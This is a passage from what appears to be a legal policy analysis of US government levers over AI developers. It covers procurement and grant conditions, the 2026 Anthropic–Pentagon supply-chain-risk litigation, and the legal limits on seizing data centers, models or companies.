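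LawAI's 2024 memorandum relied on this lenient reading, but courts had already begun to narrow it. In 2021 President Biden ordered federal contractors, who employ about a fifth of American workers, to require Covid vaccinations. Three appeals courts ruled that the order was probably unlawful. The Sixth Circuit thought the Procurement Act lets the President make the government's purchasing more efficient, but not the operations of its contractors. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits said the mandate needed clearer authorization from Congress. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in 2023, but vacated its decision after Biden ended the mandate.

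Not all courts apply the test strictly. The Fifth and Tenth Circuits upheld Biden's order raising the minimum wage on federal contracts to $15 an hour, while the Ninth rejected it. The wage order dealt with pay for work connected to federal contracts, whereas a vaccination also affects workers outside their jobs.

The government would have a good case for requiring tests of a model it is buying, because a model that leaks data or makes things up is a bad purchase. It would have a much weaker case for telling a contractor which other models it may train. The case for requiring outside safety audits of the whole company, like those the Super Intelligence Force wants, is somewhere between the two in strength.

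### How a clause gets into a contract

Most federal contracts take their standard terms from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The Pentagon, NASA and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, issue it jointly. To add a clause, they normally publish a draft, take comments for about 60 days, and then issue a final rule. This often takes more than a year. The clause then goes into new contracts, but adding it to an existing contract usually requires the company's agreement.

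Agencies can move faster by approving a "deviation" from the standard terms. In 2021, for example, officials had a vaccine clause ready three weeks after Biden's order. The White House budget office can also tell agencies by memo what to negotiate. Neither method helps much in an emergency, because a developer can still decline to sign.

### Why grant conditions usually need Congress

The Constitution gives Congress the power to spend, so an agency can generally attach a condition to a grant only if a statute allows it. In 2017 the Justice Department required cities to help with immigration enforcement to get certain police grants. Most of the appeals courts that heard challenges ruled that Congress hadn't authorized those conditions.

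Congress can write much stronger terms itself. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, companies that take federal money to build chip factories must limit their expansion in China for ten years. But even Congress can't use a grant to control what a recipient says outside the funded program, as the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013).

Grants matter less for frontier developers than for chipmakers or universities, because the leading developers raise money privately. Federal land might interest them more. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to lease sites for AI data centers on terms that included a requirement to protect model weights. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025.

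### What federal AI buyers ask for

Three memos from the White House budget office set the main rules for civilian agencies. Two date from April 2025. One tells agencies to avoid depending on a single vendor and to stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without permission. The other requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as AI used in decisions about benefits, before using it. The requirement applies to agencies, though they will often need information from vendors to meet it.

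The third memo, from December 2025, carries out Trump's order against "woke AI". Agencies' contracts must require language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, model documentation, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. The order told officials to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

None of the three memos requires a vendor to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power company. Federal buyers could ask for such tests, but so far they have mostly asked about data, reliability and political bias.

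In March 2026 the GSA proposed a contract clause that would let the government use a purchased AI system for "any lawful" purpose and would prohibit the system from refusing requests based on its developer's policies. Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon had just ended over the same demand.

### How much is a contract worth to a developer?

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Those are ceilings, so the companies might receive much less. Even if the Pentagon spent a whole ceiling in one year, the money would hardly matter to the largest developers:

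| Company | Revenue | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than $30 billion a year (annual rate in April 2026) | Under 0.7% |
| OpenAI | More than $20 billion a year (annual rate at the end of 2025) | Under 1% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | About $400 billion (2025) | About 0.05% |

Anthropic's agreement runs for two years, which halves its share. The company still had $131 billion in October 2026, about 650 times the ceiling. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered their models to civilian agencies for $1 in 2025, so they clearly weren't after immediate revenue. They may have wanted government users who would pay more later, or the credibility of federal work.

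A blacklisting can cost a company far more than a lost contract because other customers react to it. Anthropic estimated that all the measures against it combined would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is at least 20 times what the Pentagon agreement could pay in a year.

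### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American defense and intelligence agencies started using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025, the Pentagon used a dedicated version called Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and it couldn't see how the military used the model.

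In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", but the company kept the two bans. In emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael, chief executive Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI could do. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another vendor.

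Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's ultimatum, which included the threat to use the Defense Production Act, expired on February 27, 2026. Anthropic had publicly rejected it the day before. That afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

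Treasury, State, Homeland Security and other agencies began cutting Anthropic off within days. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and on March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, even though that work was unrelated to the military.

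### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the Pentagon keep a risky supplier out of its systems. They look similar but differ in ways that turned out to matter:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
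| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| What the Pentagon can protect | National security systems | A broader range of information technology |
| Where the company can sue | District court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Anthropic therefore had to file two cases, and it did so on the same day, March 9. The courts have made four main rulings:

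| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Northern District of California | Temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion, but agreed to hear the case quickly |
| August 27 | Northern District of California | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the § 4713 exclusion, 2-1 |

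In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system means someone acting covertly, not a vendor that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps required under § 3252. He had to tell Congress which milder measures the Pentagon had considered, but his letters didn't mention any. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

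The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on defense contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Lin also ruled for Anthropic on its retaliation and due process claims, but stressed that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI vendor it liked.

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the exclusion, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. The judges weighed that against what they called "relatively contained" financial harm to one company, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

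In September, Judges Katsas and Rao read § 4713 as covering a supplier's actions regardless of motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skillfully controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a company that limits how the military can use its model may be manipulating the model to deny a use. The judges also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

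Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was worried about deception, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling could turn a defense against foreign spying into a way to coerce American vendors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements pointed to different threats.

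Henderson's reading seems better, although the majority's currently binds the parties. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests it means something similar. The majority's reading would also cover almost any software vendor with a usage policy that the Pentagon disliked. The majority does have a point about the text, since "any person" is broader than "an adversary", and a system can fail at a bad moment whether its supplier is hostile or just stubborn.

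### Where the case stands

Both decisions can stand because they concern different laws and neither court can overrule the other. Lin's ruling removed Trump's governmentwide ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the § 3252 designation. The § 4713 exclusion remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contractors' work on them. Civilian agencies are free to use Claude. According to CGTN (2026), the law behind the D.C. case could let the government extend the blacklist to civilian agencies after an interagency review.

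On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

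Meanwhile, the government has kept working with Anthropic. The company briefed agencies on Mythos before releasing it to outside partners in April 2026, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began deploying the model that month. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

### Can terms spread through contractors and cloud companies?

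A federal contract clause can apply to companies that never deal with the government, because a contractor may have to pass it on to its suppliers. Agencies often get AI models through a cloud or software company. The GSA's proposed clause would make the contractor responsible for the compliance of the model's developer, so a developer that wanted federal users would have to accept the terms even if it never signed a federal contract.

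The government's reach through contracts has limits. The standard rules for commercial products require contractors to pass on only a short list of clauses to subcontractors. Even the designation of Anthropic under § 3252 was narrower than many customers feared. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and could use it under a general license to write software for military systems, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

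Companies may go further than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that isn't sure what the law requires may switch models rather than risk losing its federal business.

Taken literally, Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic would have made Amazon and Google choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, because both do business with the military and supply Anthropic with computing power. If they had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic could have been unable to train and run its models, even though the government has no direct power to order it to stop.

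Congress can authorize that kind of pressure. Since 2020 a federal law has generally barred agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Huawei or ZTE equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. Hegseth had no such statute for Anthropic. A President who tried to get the same result through the Procurement Act would face the objections that defeated the vaccine mandate.

### The case for using buying power

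The government can set contract terms without a foreign interest or an emergency, because the developer agrees to them. The Supreme Court said in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government can generally choose whom it deals with and on what terms. If agencies required safety tests and bought the same model as everyone else, other customers would benefit too. Developers could keep those tests from covering their commercial models by selling agencies a separate version, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov.

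Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the military to choose another vendor, and several were available, but it doesn't explain why the government also had to penalize Anthropic's business with other customers.

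The government's power as a buyer is probably its safest legal basis for setting terms on a particular purchase, but it is a poor substitute for regulation. It works only if the developer wants the government's business, and the most dangerous model might belong to a company that doesn't. It also lets officials favor some companies over others. The most prominent use of this power against a frontier developer was meant to remove limits on a model, not to make it safer. A later administration could use the same methods to demand more restrictions, and a company that objected would have the same trouble getting a quick court ruling.

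### What contracts add to each function

Support for all six functions is indirect at best:

| Function | What a contract could require | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compel reporting | Test results, incident reports and model documentation | Mostly covers the model the government buys |
| Compel testing | Safety tests before delivery | Tests of the developer's other models would be contested |
| Restrict exports | Keeping the government's version in the United States | The developer can still export its other versions |
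| Halt training | A promise not to train certain models | The link to efficient purchasing is very weak |
| Secure weights | Security standards for the purchased model | The developer may protect other copies less well |
| Take control | Use of the model for any lawful purpose | The government controls its own use, not the company |

Blacklisting can serve these functions only indirectly, by making a company that depends on federal contractors more willing to agree to them. But it can also remove the government's influence, because once the Pentagon has excluded a developer, it has no contract through which to ask for tests or better security.

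The test-case developer has no federal contracts and sells nothing, so the government can't influence it by offering or withdrawing business. Officials could try to reach it through suppliers, for example by barring chipmakers and cloud companies with federal contracts from dealing with developers that skip safety tests. Courts would probably block this unless Congress passed a new statute like the one on Huawei equipment.

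## Can the government take over an AI company, its models or its data centers?

The President has no general power to seize an American company. President Truman tried to take over the steel industry in 1952 and lost in the Supreme Court. The main surviving seizure laws let the government run a plant only after its owner refuses or fails to fill a military order. The government can also buy a stake in a company with its consent, as it did with Intel in 2025.

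### The steel seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the United Steelworkers called a nationwide strike. A few hours before it was due to begin, Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The secretary told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

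In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held 6-3 that President Truman's seizure of the steel mills was unlawful. Truman's lawyers didn't claim that any statute authorized it. They relied on his constitutional powers as a whole, including his role as commander in chief. Justice Black wrote for the majority that this role doesn't let a President take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production, even during a war.

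The government also argued that the companies should wait and claim compensation later. The Court rejected this argument, partly because the harm to a company when the government runs its business is hard to measure. It also doubted that owners could collect compensation for a seizure that no law authorized. An AI developer could use both points to ask for a quick injunction, since it could lose its lead over competitors after a few months under government management.

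### Jackson's three categories

Courts now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, than on Black's. Jackson joined the majority but sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done:

- **Congress has authorized the action.** The President's power is at its greatest. A seizure that followed one of the surviving statutes would belong here.
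- **Congress has neither authorized nor ruled it out.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result depends heavily on events. A President seizing an AI developer would argue that Congress had never considered the question.
- **The action conflicts with what Congress wants.** The President's power is at its "lowest ebb" and courts will rarely uphold the action.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already set out when the government could take a plant, and Truman had ignored those rules. Some of those rules are still in force, so seizing an AI developer without following them would probably fall in the third category too.

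The President's best reply would be that a dangerous model differs from a strike. Justice Jackson would give the commander in chief wide latitude against threats from abroad, but not in a "lawful economic struggle between industry and labor". If a foreign military had hijacked an American model and was using it to attack air defenses, troops who disconnected the data center could plausibly claim to be repelling an attack. That claim might justify using force for a few hours, but it would hardly justify running the company for months.

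### The requisition power that lapsed in 1953

Title II of the original Defense Production Act (DPA) let the President requisition property for the national defense. Truman's lawyers said one of its seizure provisions was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the steel crisis. In 1953 Congress renewed Titles I, III and VII but let Title II expire, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

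In *Youngstown*, the Court counted it against Truman that Congress had declined to add a seizure power to a labor law in 1947. The history of Title II is at least as bad for a President, because Congress granted the power, let it expire, and hasn't restored it in dozens of later renewals. The expiration doesn't itself prohibit seizures, though, and Congress may simply have thought the power was no longer needed because the Korean War was ending.

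The lapse also makes it harder to find a seizure power elsewhere in the DPA. Title I lets the President "allocate" facilities, and the government might claim that this lets it allocate a data center to itself. The developer would point out that Congress put requisitioning in a separate title, which suggests that "allocate" meant something less than requisitioning.

### Two plant-seizure statutes

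Two older powers are still law. One is in the Military Selective Service Act, the law on the military draft, at 50 U.S.C. § 3816 (*Utilization of industry*). The other is a wartime power at 10 U.S.C. § 4882 (*Industrial mobilization*), formerly § 2538.

| | 50 U.S.C. § 3816 | 10 U.S.C. § 4882 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Peace or war | War, or when war is imminent |
| What the government can order | "Articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the former Atomic Energy Commission | "Necessary products or materials" that the company makes or could make |
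| What it can seize | A "plant, mine, or other facility" | A "plant" that can make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies" for the armed forces |
| What must happen first | The company refuses or fails to fill the order | The company refuses the order |
| What the owner gets | Fair rental | Fair rental |

(Section 606(c) of the Communications Act also allows some takeovers, but it fits a data center very poorly.)

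Under both statutes, the government must place an order before it can take control of a data center. A developer could keep control by filling the order under protest while it sued. Refusing the order is a crime under both statutes, punishable by up to three years in prison.

Orders under Section 3816 can also be slow. If an order costs more than $25 million, the government must notify the armed services committees and wait until Congress has been in session for 60 days. This would apply to a $200 million order, the ceiling on the Pentagon's AI agreements. Either chamber can block the order during that time, although the Supreme Court struck down a similar one-chamber veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Officials could avoid the wait by placing an order for $25 million or less.

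Section 4882 has no waiting period, but the government would have to show that the country was at war or that war was imminent. A military appeals court ruled in 1970 that "time of war" in another part of military law meant a declared war, which excluded Vietnam. Section 4882 is broader because it also covers imminent war. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit described the country as being in an active military conflict, and officials could have argued that this conflict met the section's requirement.

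### Is a model an "article" and a data center a "plant"?

A data center easily qualifies as a "facility" under § 3816. Under § 4882, it has to be a "plant" for "manufacturing", and running a model to answer questions isn't obviously manufacturing. The government would argue that training produces a model, and that a modern military needs models as much as spare parts.

These statutes are harder to apply to the model itself. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade law meant physical things, not digital files. A court might read "articles" in § 3816 the same way. "Products" in § 4882 could more easily include software.

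Neither seizure statute explicitly covers services, and most customers get a frontier model as an online service. An order for a copy of the weights on a drive would fit those statutes better. The Defense Production Act does explicitly cover services, although Lawfare described its main powers as designed for steel mills and tank factories.

The phrase "exclusively for the use of the armed forces" describes what Congress has authorized the government to buy, not who else uses the product, so it would restrict the government less than it seems to. If Congress had funded an AI system just for the military, the government could order one from a developer that also sold similar models to the public.

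The biggest limit for AI safety is that neither § 3816 nor § 4882 lets officials seize a data center to switch off a dangerous model. Section 3816 lets the government operate a seized facility to produce what the military ordered, and § 4882 is similar. A training run might stop anyway if the government needed the chips for its own order. But if the order was a pretext, the developer could argue that officials were using a supply law to regulate AI.

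### Confiscating foreign property

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack. The owner must be a foreign person, organization or country that the President determines took part in or helped with the hostilities or attack. In March 2003 President George W. Bush used this power to take about $1.7 billion in frozen Iraqi assets.

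If the United States were fighting a country that owned shares in an American developer or a data center on American soil, the President could take the shares or the data center. The President couldn't use this power to take an American developer's own model, even if enemy hackers had used the model.

### Eminent domain

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation", but officials also need a statute that authorizes the taking and money to pay for it. Under the general condemnation law, an agency that has authority to acquire real estate can go to court to take it from an unwilling owner. A second law lets title pass as soon as the agency files a declaration of taking and deposits the amount it thinks the property is worth.

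An agency with authority and funding to acquire a data center site could own the land and building within a day. Its claim to the chips would be less certain, because they are equipment that the owner can remove, and the model weights aren't real estate. Congress has passed laws for requisitioning some movable property, such as merchant ships in an emergency, but no equivalent law for AI chips or models.

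### Using patents and copyrights without permission

Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the government can use a patented invention or copyrighted work without the owner's permission. The owner can sue for compensation but can't get an injunction. After the 2001 anthrax attacks, officials considered using this power to buy generic versions of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut the drug's price.

Section 1498 would let the government use a developer's patented training method, or hire a competitor to use it. But the government would have to know how the method worked, and the most valuable details are usually trade secrets. Section 1498 gives officials no right to enter a developer's buildings or demand its files.

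If the Pentagon had a copy of a model's weights on its own servers and kept running the model after the contract ended, the developer could sue for money. But if its claim was copyright infringement, it couldn't get a court to order the Pentagon to stop. It is also unclear whether copyright covers weights, since an automated process produces them.

### What a takeover would cost

The government must normally pay owners the market value of what it takes. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of public trading, November 19, 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is more than 2,300 times the $750 million that the DPA Fund can carry over from year to year. The company had been worth $2.01 trillion shortly before noon, so the compensation could have differed by about $260 billion depending on the time of the taking.

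Taking only the weights might not be much cheaper than taking the whole company. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets, and a developer without its models would lose most of its business. If the government took a copy and left the original, it might owe something closer to a license fee.

Temporary control can cost far less. The government took over a coal mine in 1943 to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court upheld an award of $2,241 for operating losses. But the mine had kept selling coal. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army's takeover had left a laundry unable to serve its customers, and the Court said the owner should also be paid for the loss of that trade. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Anthropic's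 revenue was approaching $47 billion a year in May, so a month without customers would have meant about $3.9 billion in lost sales.

The government doesn't always have to pay. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing for oil terminals the Army had destroyed in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. Officials might rely on that case if they erased a model in wartime to stop an enemy from capturing it.

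### Seizing a company without its researchers

Truman's seizure of the steel mills worked for a few weeks because the existing managers kept running them, as his order directed, and the steelworkers stayed on the job. If the government took over an AI developer, its staff might resign.

The government couldn't force a seized company's employees to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and although Congress can authorize a military draft, the last authority to induct people expired in 1973. The company could probably keep serving customers for a while with a small staff, but training a new model or fixing a dangerous one would be much harder without the people who built the existing models.

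Officials could try to hire an AI company's employees. LawAI points to section 703 of the Defense Production Act, which lets agencies recruit outside the normal civil service and pay higher salaries. Section 710 lets agencies train a reserve of outside experts for government jobs in an emergency, but no reserve units are active, and LawAI says the program was underfunded and mismanaged. Under both sections, people must agree to serve.

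### Buying a stake

In August 2025 the government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel with Intel's agreement. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) explains that the money came from the CHIPS Act, which funds American chip factories. Intel received its grants sooner, and the Commerce Department released the company from many of the grants' obligations.

Almost no statute expressly lets an agency take shares in return for a grant or permit. The government instead relies on broad statutory language about contracts and financial assistance that doesn't rule out taking shares. Harrell thinks the deal that gave the government shares in Intel probably complied with the text of the CHIPS Act but seemed contrary to its spirit, because the government didn't get a guarantee of new factories instead.

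A controlling stake would be harder to justify than a minority one. Under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, an agency needs specific authorization to "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency". The government would argue that a commercial AI developer isn't acting as an agency. It might also use Title III of the Defense Production Act, which allows some purchases "without regard to the limitations of existing law", though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

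Such deals rarely reach court because the company agreed to them, possibly under pressure. Harrell suggests that a competitor, a shareholder whose stake shrank, or a company that lost a grant for refusing one might sue, but each would face procedural obstacles.

In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea of a partnership "a beautiful thing". OpenAI's Sam Altman had been pitching a government stake to officials. According to Moon (2026), Altman's idea was for US sovereign funds to get 5% of each leading company. A 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth about $88 billion at its first-day closing value.

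A 5% stake wouldn't give the government much say at Anthropic, whose founders hold a special class of shares. A golden share with a veto over releases would give the government more control, even if the share was worth almost nothing.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that, according to Lichtenberg, would make the largest AI companies hand over half their stock as a one-time tax, giving the public voting rights and board seats. A President couldn't do this without Congress. If Congress passed the bill, the companies would probably argue that it was a taking without compensation, not a tax. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the plan nationalization and warned of something like China's social credit system. Shortly before Anthropic went public, Hornstein predicted in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that such plans would take much longer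 than the listing.

Officials may not need to own an AI company to get what they want from it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes formal seizure as the most extreme of a range of controls, and argues that it is more useful to ask who has custody of a model and who decides on its release. The government had already influenced the release of GPT-5.6 without owning a share of OpenAI.

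### Authority in peace and in war

| What the government wants to do | Peacetime | Wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Run a data center to fill a military order its owner refused | Contested, and the government would probably lose | Contested, with a stronger case under § 4882 |
| Take over a company because its model is dangerous | None | None, except perhaps brief force against an attack |
| Take a data center's land and building | Clear if Congress has authorized and funded it, otherwise none | The same |
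| Use patented methods or copyrighted code it already has | Clear, with compensation | Clear, with compensation |
| Confiscate a hostile foreigner's shares | None, unless there has been an attack | Clear |
| Own part of a developer | Indirect | Indirect |

The plant-seizure statutes apply to any company that can make what the government orders, even one with no foreign owners, so being purely domestic would give the test-case developer little protection. Never having sold its model might not help either, because § 3816 covers facilities that the owner could readily convert, and § 4882 covers products the company is capable of making. The developer's best defense would be that officials who only want a model switched off aren't trying to buy anything.
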